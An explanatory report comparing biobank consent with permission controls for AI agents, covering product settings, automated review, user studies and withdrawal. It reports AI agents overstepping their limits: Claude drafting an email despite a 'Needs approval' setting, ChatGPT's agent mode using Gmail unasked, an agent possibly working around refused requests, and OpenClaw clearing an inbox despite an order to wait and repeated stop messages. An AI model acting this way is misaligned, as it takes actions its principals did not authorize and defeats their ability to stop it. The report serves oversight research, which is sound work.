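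An agent may be able to send an email that the person it works for hasn't authorized. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish a grant, which gives an agent part of a person's authority for a task under stated conditions, from an approval, which confirms one sensitive operation or expands the grant. They also point out that permission to read a document needn't include permission to send it to anyone. An approval can remain in force after the person has changed their mind, for example while a message is waiting in a queue.

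### What researchers build and what companies sell

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Alexandra Michael and Franziska Roesner of the University of Washington compare 21 research systems and open-source tools with five commercial agents. They sort the systems by how a person states a policy, how the software turns that policy into rules, and how it checks actions against them.

In six of the 21 systems, the man could write "never send anything about the estate without asking me" in ordinary words. Five offer a fixed list of choices, such as "always", "once" and "never". Three label information as private or public and stop private information from flowing to public destinations. Another three let him write structured rules or program code. One system offers two of these methods, so it is counted twice. The remaining five don't ask him to state a policy, and instead predict what he would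 allow from his request and its context.

Ordinary language is easiest for the user, but some of these systems use an AI model to translate the user's sentence into rules, and the translation can be wrong. Twelve of the 21 systems check actions without relying on a model's judgment, either through ordinary code or by asking the user. Michael and Roesner found no system that combined such checks with a formally defined policy and little effort for the user.

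Only six of the 21 prototypes clearly let people change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow changes only between sessions. Two more adjust their rules based on what the user allows or refuses, but the user can't undo the adjustment. Michael and Roesner criticize the assumption that a one-time decision holds in all future circumstances. However, researchers usually build a prototype to test one idea, so they may have left out a settings page because they weren't testing it. The count is therefore better evidence of what interests researchers than of what is hard to build.

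The commercial agents were Anthropic's chatbot Claude; Claude Cowork, which carries out tasks on the user's computer; OpenAI's ChatGPT, in both its chat mode and its "agent mode", which controls a remote web browser; and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner opened a new account for each one and granted a few permissions. They asked the agents to do tasks such as drafting and sending an email, repeated the tasks under every available setting, then revoked the permission and tried again.

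Four of the five agents relied at least partly on prompts, whereas only three of the 21 research systems ask the person to decide as the agent works. The commercial agents also mostly let users change their permissions later, though the settings didn't always do what a user would expect:

- With Claude set to "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, it created one without asking. When the researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.
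- Claude Cowork kept its access to a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without the access, but an old session still had it when reopened. The only ways to end it for good seemed to be the computer's own security settings or removing the app.
- ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that needed permission. Its agent mode had no permissions to set, and it used Gmail without asking.

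Codex did better on one point, because automated review was off unless the user turned it on. Once on, though, it applied to every tool in the session.

An unrequested draft does little harm, since the man can delete it. But he chose the setting that seemed to guarantee the agent would ask him first, and no other setting would have guaranteed that, short of blocking the tool. Michael and Roesner couldn't see inside the products. The products also change quickly, so the results describe mid-2026, and some of the faults may be gone now.

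### A consumer assistant's settings

Anthropic's documentation for late 2026 uses the term "connector" for a link between Claude and an outside service, such as the man's mailbox. Once he signs in to the service, Claude can reach whatever his account can reach. One page lists all his connected services, and there he can disconnect each one, change its settings or review its access. He can also switch a service on or off for a single conversation.

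When people use Claude through an employer, the organization's owners can set each of a connector's tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". For example, they might let Claude search email but not send it. Employees can't override these choices. A separate organization setting controls whether staff may choose "Allow for all tasks" when Cowork asks to use a tool that changes something. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, this setting is off by default.

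When Claude works in a web browser, it uses different controls. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as it stood at the end of August 2026, describes three modes:

- **Manually approve.** Claude asks before acting, and the user can allow one action, allow everything on that website, or refuse.
- **Automatically approve.** Claude checks each action for safety, blocks those it judges unsafe, and sometimes stops to ask. This is the default in the extension's newer side panel.
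- **Skip all approvals.** Claude doesn't stop to ask, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

Whatever the user chooses, Claude must ask before entering potentially sensitive information into a page, and it may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete emails. The man's agent could therefore compare coffee prices but not buy coffee. A settings page lists the websites he has chosen to always allow, lets him revoke permission for each one, and shows his permission history.

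Sending email isn't on the prohibited list. If he chose "always allow" for his webmail site, the permission would cover the reply to the lawyer as well as the note to the dentist. Anthropic advises users to supervise closely, or return to manual approval, when the work involves money, important files or "messages sent as you".

### A coding agent's settings

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In late November 2026, Anthropic listed six modes for it:

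| Mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Manual | It asks before most file edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | It edits files in the project folder freely, and asks about most other things |
| Plan | It investigates and proposes a plan, and doesn't edit the code until the user approves |
| Auto | A second model reviews actions in the user's place |
| Don't ask | It refuses anything that would otherwise need a prompt |
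| Bypass permissions | It runs almost everything without a check |

Users can add standing rules to any mode, though "allow" rules make no difference in bypass mode. The program checks "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", so users can't make exceptions to a broad "deny" rule. For example, someone who denies every command for a cloud service can't then allow one harmless command for it. Anthropic notes that the program, not the AI model, enforces these rules, so a model that misreads its instructions can't loosen them. But the rules for commands match text, so a rule against commands beginning "git push", which uploads code, misses the same command written slightly differently.

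A manual prompt offers up to four answers: yes, yes without asking again, yes with a switch to auto mode, and no. If the user chooses "yes without asking again" for a command, the program saves a rule that applies to future sessions in the same project. For file changes, that permission ends with the session. Users can open a list of all their rules at any time, which shows the file each one comes from. If they remove a rule while the agent is working, the change applies from the agent's next action.

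Many users have written rules that permit almost anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands. It also reports that 5% had allowed any command outright and 43% had rules that amount to nearly the same thing, though it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

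### Compared with a consent platform

Most of what a consent platform offers exists somewhere in these settings, though seldom in one place:

| | CTRL and CHRIS | Claude with connectors and a browser | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person see every current permission in one place? | Yes | Partly: one page for connected services, another for approved websites | Nearly: one list of rules, which leaves out limits stated in conversation |
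| Is there a record of what happened under each permission? | CTRL can send a notice each time the study shares data, and lists the projects publicly | A permission history for the browser | Session transcripts and a list of recently blocked actions |
| Does permission have an end date? | CHRIS stores samples for 30 years, but its optional choices last until changed | Approved websites and connected services stay until the user removes them | Some approvals end with the session, but saved rules don't |
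| Can the person narrow permission without canceling it? | Yes, by type of use, and in CTRL also by type of user | Yes, by service, website and, in some settings, tool | Yes, by tool, command or folder |

The records differ most, because CTRL sends its notices to the participant herself. Anthropic logs the actions Claude takes through connectors, but a company's log is little help to a user who can't look up the actions taken under each permission. The man would want to open "send email" and see every message the agent had sent under it. Today he would probably look in his sent folder, where the agent's messages may be mixed with his own.

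Another difference is that consent platforms divide permission by who will use the data and for what purpose, while agent settings mostly divide it by tool, website or command. The man can stop the agent from sending email, but he has no setting that lets it write about appointments while keeping it away from the estate. *From Chat to Agent* (2026), a conference paper on consent, proposes permissions limited to a task, which would be closer to what he needs. Until such settings exist, he can set that limit only by telling the agent in words, which something then has to interpret.

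### When automated review becomes the default

Anthropic has increasingly given the job of review to a model. It introduced automated review in Claude Code as an optional preview in March and opened it to all users in July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). From August 14, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had already set another default. By late November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, except in organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health privacy law. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would also start in auto mode the next week on Pro, Max and Team. Enterprise customers were to get an email before the change reached them.

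The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It first makes a quick judgment that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the user's request sets what is authorized, and anything the agent decides on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program's code) doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them from the shared server.

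Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real cases of overreach, meaning actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. The reviewer let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

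Under manual approval, the man reads the reply to the lawyer and agrees to that reply. Under automated review, he last expressed his wishes when he told the agent to answer routine messages, and the reviewer works out whether that instruction covers selling a house. He therefore consents earlier and to more, and the limits of that consent depend on how he happened to word his request.

Anthropic has published rules for how Claude Code interprets limits and approvals that users state in conversation. If a user says "don't push", a reviewer that checks the agent's actions blocks matching ones until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent believes the reason for it has passed. An approval has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, and normally covers one occasion. But the software doesn't save the user's limits as rules. The reviewer rereads the conversation each time, so a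 limit may be lost if the program has shortened a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule to anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

The program notifies users when the reviewer blocks an action and lists the action so that they can approve it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to prompting. The program doesn't ask about actions the reviewer allows, including any it allowed by mistake. Users who want to keep deciding about a particular kind of action can write an "ask" rule, which still produces a prompt in auto mode.

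The arrangement looks much like the "deep" broad consent that Mikkelsen and colleagues propose, with a model checking the scope of each action. But telling users only about blocked actions would hardly meet the proposal's condition of regular news. The proposal's reviewers would be people, whereas Anthropic supplies both the agent and the model that reviews it.

New users also start in auto mode without having chosen it, after seeing a single notice. Their silence isn't good evidence of a preference, as with the couples in Mackenzie's Mission who never opened the consent page. Anthropic replies that manual approval had often become a habit, since users approved 97% of prompts. Automated review adds a check to sessions that used to run in bypass mode, but Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for a user who had been reading each prompt with care.

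## How well do people supervise an agent through permission controls?

Anthropic argues for automated review on the grounds that many people have stopped reading permission prompts. If that is true, per-action approval protects them much less than it seems to. Biobank participants rarely changed their consent settings, but researchers seldom asked them to decide anything after enrollment. Agents ask for approval often, so researchers can measure how people respond.

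### Eighteen actions in one day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested three kinds of permission control on 113 American adults who don't work in software. Each of them supervised the same simulated assistant through one scripted day, which included sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing the plans for a trip. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were part of the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: phoning the airport, adding $12 of travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, announcing the trip publicly, reading the user's bank transactions and reading their private messages. The screen didn't show which actions were overreach.

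People in one group approved or refused every action. In another group, a model had already reviewed the actions, letting eight run and referring ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. People in the last group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

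| | Per-action approval (34 people) | Automated review (44 people) | Standing rules (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, including setting the rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach that the person or the system blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that the person approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

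The people with standing rules had the weakest protection. After adjusting for differences between the actions, Yan estimates that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). That means they let through about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person in a single day. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time, because people first had to set them.

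### Why "ask me first" protected people so little

Standing rules settle a question in advance only if people choose "do it automatically" or "never". Yan's participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me first", and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four categories. Most overreach therefore came to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of it. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically.

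If these people had approved overreach prompts only as often as the people who judged every action, about 95 of their 245 overreach actions (39%) would have run, almost the same share as in the per-action group. So the rules themselves let very little through, and nearly all of the gap came from how people answered the prompts.

Selection explains some of that. A strict person who chose "never" for deletions saw no prompts about deletions, so the remaining prompts went to more permissive people. But selection can't explain everything, because the group with rules let 60% of all overreaching actions run, even counting those that "never" blocked, while the per-action group let 40% run. Yan can't say why. Perhaps people who have just written rules feel they have already dealt with the risk, but nobody has tested that.

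The choice of "ask me first" was often sensible. Before the day began, everyone judged two example actions in each category. When people with rules gave different answers to the two examples, their rule for that category was usually "ask me first" (53 of 66 cases). Someone might want the assistant to pay a fee that a task requires but not to buy an optional extra, and a single rule for "spend money" can't express this. Rules set to "never" blocked 11 actions that the day's tasks required.

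People's choices about reading private information are harder to explain this way. The day's tasks didn't require it, so "never" would have stopped all the overreach in that category without blocking any of the tasks. Ten people chose "never", two let the assistant go ahead automatically, and 23 asked it to check with them. Asking to be consulted was reasonable when they set the rule, since they couldn't have known what the day would bring, but those 23 people then approved 17 of the 23 requests to read their private messages.

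Approving an action the agent asks about may not be a failure, even if the action falls outside the assigned task. Yan counts any such action as overreach, but someone who agrees to $12 of travel insurance has authorized it. Almost everyone in every group allowed the phone call to the airport. The experiment partly measured how firmly people held to a task that a researcher had given them. A better sign of trouble is that people contradicted themselves. In 56 cases, a person with standing rules was asked to approve an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. They may have reconsidered for good reasons, or the request may have looked harmless when it appeared with a button under it.

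The experiment has other weaknesses. It lasted about eleven minutes, and the bank account and private messages were imaginary. Partway through, Yan began recruiting only for the group with standing rules, to increase its size, so assignment wasn't random throughout. The gap was slightly larger (25 points) among people who joined before then, but only 16 of them had standing rules.

People in all three groups said they felt in control, and their ratings didn't differ reliably between groups, so the ratings alone gave no reason to prefer the permission control that blocked the most.

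Even a "never" rule works only if the software recognizes what an action does. Yan also built a prototype, separate from the experiment, in which a model sorts tools into categories by reading their descriptions. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, the prototype missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% that it should have let through.

### One dangerous command

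The 97% approval rate that Anthropic cites for Claude Code is, by itself, weak evidence of how much attention users pay to permission prompts. Most prompts concern routine commands, so someone who read every prompt carefully might approve just as many.

To test attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed only six that testers had refused.

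The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because five out of six testers who saw the command early in the session missed it. Fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures describe different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

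Anthropic published these figures about its own product to justify making automated review the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't destroy anything they cared about. People might read more carefully when their own files are at stake.

Anthropic found a similar but less dramatic pattern in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automated review. However, flagged sessions aren't typical, and users choose their own mode. If people switch to manual approval for delicate work, manual sessions will contain more harm even if they supervise them well.

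Yan's participants refused 60% of the overreach when they judged every action, while Anthropic's testers refused 14% of the dangerous commands. Yan's participants faced only 18 prompts and had nothing to do but watch the assistant, whereas the testers were also programming. The wording of the prompts probably mattered too. Yan described each action in plain language, with the recipient, amount or data involved, whereas most coding agents show a line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how agents ask for approval, found that most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, which gives users the least information of any format it examined.

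Sometimes even an expert couldn't tell from a permission prompt whether a command is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wants to build a program containing a malicious component. The prompt shows an ordinary build command, but running it lets the hidden component read the user's login key and alter the computer's settings. Asking people to read the prompt more carefully wouldn't help, because nothing in it reveals the component.

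### What developers say they do

The testers' results look worse beside what developers say about themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use coding agents, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, and 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. A third said they skimmed the requests, and a fifth said they approved them by default. If the testers were similar to the survey's respondents, many people who think they read carefully would still miss a dangerous command.

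A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests all looked alike, and after a while "I stopped caring". Another used an agent to work faster and found that clicking something every ten seconds defeated that purpose. Deadlines made people even less careful. A developer with three hours to deliver would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

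People try to save their attention for the requests that matter. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This strategy is sound, but it depends on the prompt making the danger visible, and in the example of the malicious component the request is neither a deletion nor unexpected.

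Many respondents also had fixed limits. Over 60% would never give an agent sensitive data, 58.9% would never give it their email or other personal information, and 56.1% would never let it act with full administrator rights. They were talking about coding agents, which seldom need an inbox, but someone who connects their mailbox to a household agent gives it access that most of these professionals would refuse outright.

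"Never" rules would in principle suit such limits well, but 22.4% of the respondents refused to give blanket permission and preferred to answer each time, much as Yan's participants did. Salerno and colleagues make the same comparison.

Refusing can also be less effective than it looks. One interviewee refused several permission requests from an agent he was debugging with. The agent stopped asking and carried on with the work, and he couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around his refusal. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. The man with the inbox could then specify whether he meant "don't send this reply" or "don't discuss the sale of the house with anyone".

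Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, so people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to take part. They also relied only on what participants said about their habits, which is a particular problem when studying attention.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People who use an agent a lot tend to change how they supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed how people used Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, when the program asked for approval by default. People in their first 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over the same span of experience, people also began to interrupt the agent more often, from about 5% of its turns to about 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts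 working until it stops.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users check each action beforehand and so seldom need to step in later, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. It concludes that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, since this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic benefits from this conclusion because it sells agents that work for long stretches, but the other evidence on prompts is consistent with it.

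The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of good supervision than it first appears. Anthropic used a model to classify the reasons for interruptions. The most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most of the listed reasons concern getting the work done, so an experienced user may interrupt often and still never notice that the agent has read a file it should not have read.

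The experienced users may also have trusted agents more from the beginning, in which case some of the rise reflects who kept using the program rather than changes in individual users. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day.

People also supervise agents less on harder tasks. When other companies' software used Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic found that the model it used to label these actions tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. The decline makes practical sense because people don't want to approve 300 steps, but complex tasks also give an agent more chances to do something its principal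 didn't intend.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic notes that it may not stop at the right moments. The person receiving these questions expects to be consulted, so they may read them more carefully than a routine prompt, though the study didn't measure that.

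### Letting a model guess the answer

If people answer badly when an agent asks too often, software could try to learn to predict their answers. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 people online and asked them to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about whether a tool could have certain data, such as a passport number for booking travel. They could choose to always share, share this time, refuse this time, or never share. In a quarter of the questions, the researchers added data that the tool didn't need.

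People shared too much far more often than too little. At least once, 97% gave a tool something it didn't need, and fewer than one in five made the right choice for at least 90% of the data. People were more careful with sensitive items, sometimes too careful, and withheld their social security number in 46% of the cases where a tool needed it.

Each person's answers were fairly consistent, though, and many people answered alike. Wu and colleagues used both patterns to build a predictor. It combines a language model that reads a person's earlier answers with a method that finds people with similar answers, as film recommendation systems do. The predictor was right about people's decisions 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time on the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident. The remaining requests would go back to the person.

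That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. People chose to share in about 69% of the decisions in the data, so a program that always said yes would have scored 69%. The predictor also handled only firm answers, "always" and "never". Wu and colleagues left out the answers in which people wanted the tool to ask again next time, which were more than half of the total. In those cases people hadn't made up their minds, and Yan's participants wanted to leave four-fifths of their rules that way.

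The predictor was least accurate where mistakes matter most, at 59% for payment details and 62% for personal identification numbers. Most of these errors were the safer kind, in which it withheld data the person would have shared. Overall, though, it would have released 15% of the data that people had said never to share.

A predictor can also only copy the decisions it learns from, so one trained on the clicks of Anthropic's testers would learn to approve dangerous commands. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may come from habit, tiredness or a deadline. Wu and colleagues partly avoided this problem because their participants were thinking about permissions when they answered, but a commercial agent would have mostly clicks to learn from.

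Predicting people's permission decisions could help them choose which requests to examine. If a user always lets his agent confirm appointments but has never let it discuss money, a predictor could flag an email to a lawyer as unusual and ask him to review it. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar system, in which people decide uncertain cases and can revoke permissions and correct the predictor's mistakes. Nobody has tested whether people would examine these flagged requests more carefully than ordinary ones.

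### A few large decisions or many small ones

Users of Claude Code rejected 3% of permission requests and 39% of the plans it showed them before starting work. This difference may have causes other than users examining plans more carefully than requests. A user may reject a plan because it is a clumsy way to write the program, without considering safety. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary part of the work, since the agent responds with a better one. And most plans probably go to users who asked to see one.

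The 39% shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would catch a dangerous step in one. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they would. In this experiment, 36 people oversaw an agent's coding work, some of which contained defects that caused no visible error. They ran tests and looked at the output, but they didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defects, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although they found far more defects in some tasks than in others.

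The same person may also review finished code and permission requests differently. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied code review and permission prompts separately, so little is known about whether developers who check an agent's code closely also check its permission requests.

Yan's results complicate the argument for fewer decisions. The people who answered the most prompts, 18 each, blocked the most overreach. Removing some of the harmless prompts didn't make people with automated review noticeably stricter about the rest, and people with standing rules were more lenient. Cutting the number of prompts therefore isn't enough, at least over a day as short as Yan's. Anthropic's figures suggest that many prompts start to do harm after the first few dozen.

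The better argument for larger decisions is that they can show people what they need to judge. A plan can state a purpose and the steps towards it, so a person can notice a step that doesn't belong, while a prompt about a single step lacks that context. Zhong and colleagues take this further with a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The user sees what the agent did instead of a command whose effects may be unclear, and the agent can inspect and undo its own mistakes in the meantime. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents corrected the damage themselves in eight, and the changes in the other three stayed in the holding area for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted people less. But users still have to reject the harmful changes that agents don't correct, and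 *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that some would accept them.

Reviewing everything at the end also has a drawback, because an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 people preferred confirming some steps along the way to confirming once at the end.

The evidence favors asking people to make a small number of decisions, each about a meaningful piece of work, with its consequences shown in plain language, and letting them set firm "never" rules for the few things they are sure about. This is an inference from studies that differ in almost everything else, and none of them put the same dangerous step into both a plan and a prompt and counted how many people noticed it in each. For now, a man using an agent to settle his mother's estate has better grounds for expecting to notice the sale of her house in a one-page plan than in the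 fortieth prompt of the afternoon, but he can't be sure of noticing it in either.

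## What does withdrawing permission undo?

A person who misses a bad decision when it comes up can still withdraw her permission later. Biobanks have had to decide what withdrawal means for stored blood and for data already shared with other researchers. In general, it stops future uses but doesn't undo most past ones. With AI agents, even stopping future actions is difficult, because an agent's work may continue in places the principal can't see.

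### Three ways to leave UK Biobank

Members of UK Biobank can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. UK Biobank offers them three options:

| Option | Contact with her | New information from her health records | Research on what it already holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further contact | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| No further access | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| No further use | Stops | Stops | Stops, and UK Biobank destroys her data and samples |

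If a participant chooses "no further contact", UK Biobank keeps collecting information from her health records, but she stops receiving news that might give her a reason to withdraw completely. Only "no further use" ends research on her data, and it ends all of it, so someone who objects only to insurance research also has to withdraw her data from heart research. UK Biobank says very few people have withdrawn, and it invites anyone considering it to discuss their concerns first.

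At Our Future Health, a newer British health research program, people who want less contact can change an account setting without withdrawing. Those who want to leave choose between partial withdrawal, which works like "no further access", and full withdrawal, in which the program destroys their data and samples. Even after full withdrawal, according to Our Future Health's *How can I leave the programme?*, the program keeps some data for audits, archives and troubleshooting, and it can't remove people from some research.

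In CHRIS, participants who withdraw can ask the study to destroy their samples. They can change a data-sharing setting online, but Mascalzoni and colleagues explain that anyone who wants to leave altogether contacts the study center. That extra step is defensible because participants can reverse a mistaken change to the setting, but nobody can restore a destroyed blood sample. An EXCEED participant suggested a delay before withdrawal for a similar reason.

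### What stays behind

Published results stay in place when a participant withdraws permission. A paper on heart disease in 200,000 people reports averages, and nobody can remove one person's data from an average that other scientists have already read and cited.

Withdrawal is harder to apply to data that a biobank has already shared. Australian Genomics doesn't recall data it has released, which is why the health department in Helen's story kept hers. UK Biobank can do more when researchers work on its central online platform. Since October 2025, those researchers have been able to choose to remove withdrawn participants from their projects. UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* explains that the company DNAnexus began to enforce the removal on 1 April 2026. DNAnexus gives researchers at least two weeks' notice, then takes away the project's database and any shared files that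 include the person who left. Researchers get access back when they complete an update, which takes a day or two.

This works because the biobank controls where the data are stored. It has no control over copies made elsewhere, such as those that sellers listed on Chinese shopping sites. Because of the notice period, some analyses may also still include a person's data weeks after they withdraw.

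European law also treats past and future uses of data differently. Under Article 7 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people may withdraw their consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, so if a woman withdraws on Monday, the analysis researchers did on her data the previous Friday remains lawful. Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU.

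Withdrawing consent doesn't always lead to deletion. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a person can ask an organization to erase her data, but it may refuse if it has another legal ground for keeping the data or if erasure would seriously impair the research. If it does erase the data, it must tell everyone it shared the data with, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

The rule that consent must be as easy to withdraw as to give applies where consent is the legal basis for using the data. UK Biobank relies on other grounds, though it describes its participants' consent as something they could refuse and easily withdraw. With an AI agent, the rule could cover a user's consent to a company processing their email. It doesn't cover their permission for the agent to act in their name, but it is still a good standard to borrow. If they connected their mailbox in a few clicks,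 they should be able to end the agent's authority in about as many.

### Six things to do in one evening

Suppose the man with the household agent finds that it has accepted a date for the sale of his late mother's house. He decides to end its mandate that evening. Six things need to happen, and each leaves something behind:

| Step | In his case | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel credentials | Disconnect the mailbox and remove the payment card | Other logins that the agent obtained while it had access |
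| Stop running work | Halt a half-finished grocery order | An action already under way |
| Cancel scheduled jobs | Delete the weekly order and any email set to go out tomorrow | A subscription that now runs on the shop's own system |
| Reach sub-agents | Stop another agent that is comparing removal firms for this one | Work that the other agent has passed on again |
| Tell third parties | Warn the lawyer, the grocer and the dentist | Whatever they did before they heard |
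| Reverse what he can | Cancel orders and restore deleted mail | Messages that people have already read |

Most people would probably stop after disconnecting the mailbox, because that is the control the settings page offers. Even this step can be incomplete, as Michael and Roesner found when they tried to end Claude Cowork's access to a folder. *When Consent Outlives Context* found that some deployed agents also keep approvals beyond the task they were given for, which raises the risk that an agent will do something its user no longer wants. If permissions expired automatically, users would have less to remember.

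### "I couldn't stop it from my phone"

Summer Yue works at Meta on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she described losing control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent she ran on a Mac mini. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her posts and described her screenshot on his blog.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that Yue's agent was already archiving old email from some of her accounts when she asked it to check another inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". It started clearing the inbox anyway. She messaged it from her phone, telling it to stop three times within three minutes, but it kept issuing commands, including one intended to run until everything old was gone. She ran to the computer and, as she later told the agent, could stop it only by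 killing all its processes.

Yue blamed the size of the inbox. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one held so much mail that the software had to compact the conversation, replacing the long record with a shorter one that left out her order to wait. Anthropic warns that limits users state to Claude Code in conversation can be lost the same way.

That explains why the deletions began, but not why the three new messages that arrived during the deletions failed to stop them. The agent may have been reading new messages only between pieces of work, but that is a guess.

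According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent later admitted breaking her instruction and promised not to do it again. That promise is no more binding than the instruction was, unless something other than the model enforces it. Yan similarly concludes from the case that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced limit and that a person may step in too late.

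Jenkins and colleagues say that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough understanding of the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. Yue understood what was happening and had the authority to stop it, but she lacked the power to do so from her phone because she could only message the agent, which was ignoring her. To prevent this, researchers proposing rules for clinical agents recommended a means of withdrawal that doesn't depend solely on the agent.

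A proper "stop" button in the software would be better than a message, but it may not stop everything either. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, canceling each run while a tool was working. The workflows were very small and used no AI model, so that only the framework's behavior mattered. Each tool only wrote a line in a log at the point where a real one would have sent the email or taken the payment.

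In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread (a parallel line of work that the framework couldn't interrupt) could still write its line after the program had reported the run as canceled. Three of the five were also tested with interruptible tools, which stopped cleanly. The sixth framework, written in JavaScript, let even interruptible tools finish. A user who cancels a run has no way to know which kind of tool the agent is using.

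Usually only the action in progress gets through after permission is withdrawn. Khan ranks this as less serious than the approval prompt failures reported in the same paper. The tests show that late actions can happen, but not how often. Khan also publishes a program meant to fix the problem, which gives some reason to stress it, but the tests are simple and gave the same results in at least three separate computing environments.

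Killing the processes worked for Yue because her computer was issuing the commands, but it wouldn't have stopped work the agent had already handed to another company.

### When has an agent's authority really ended?

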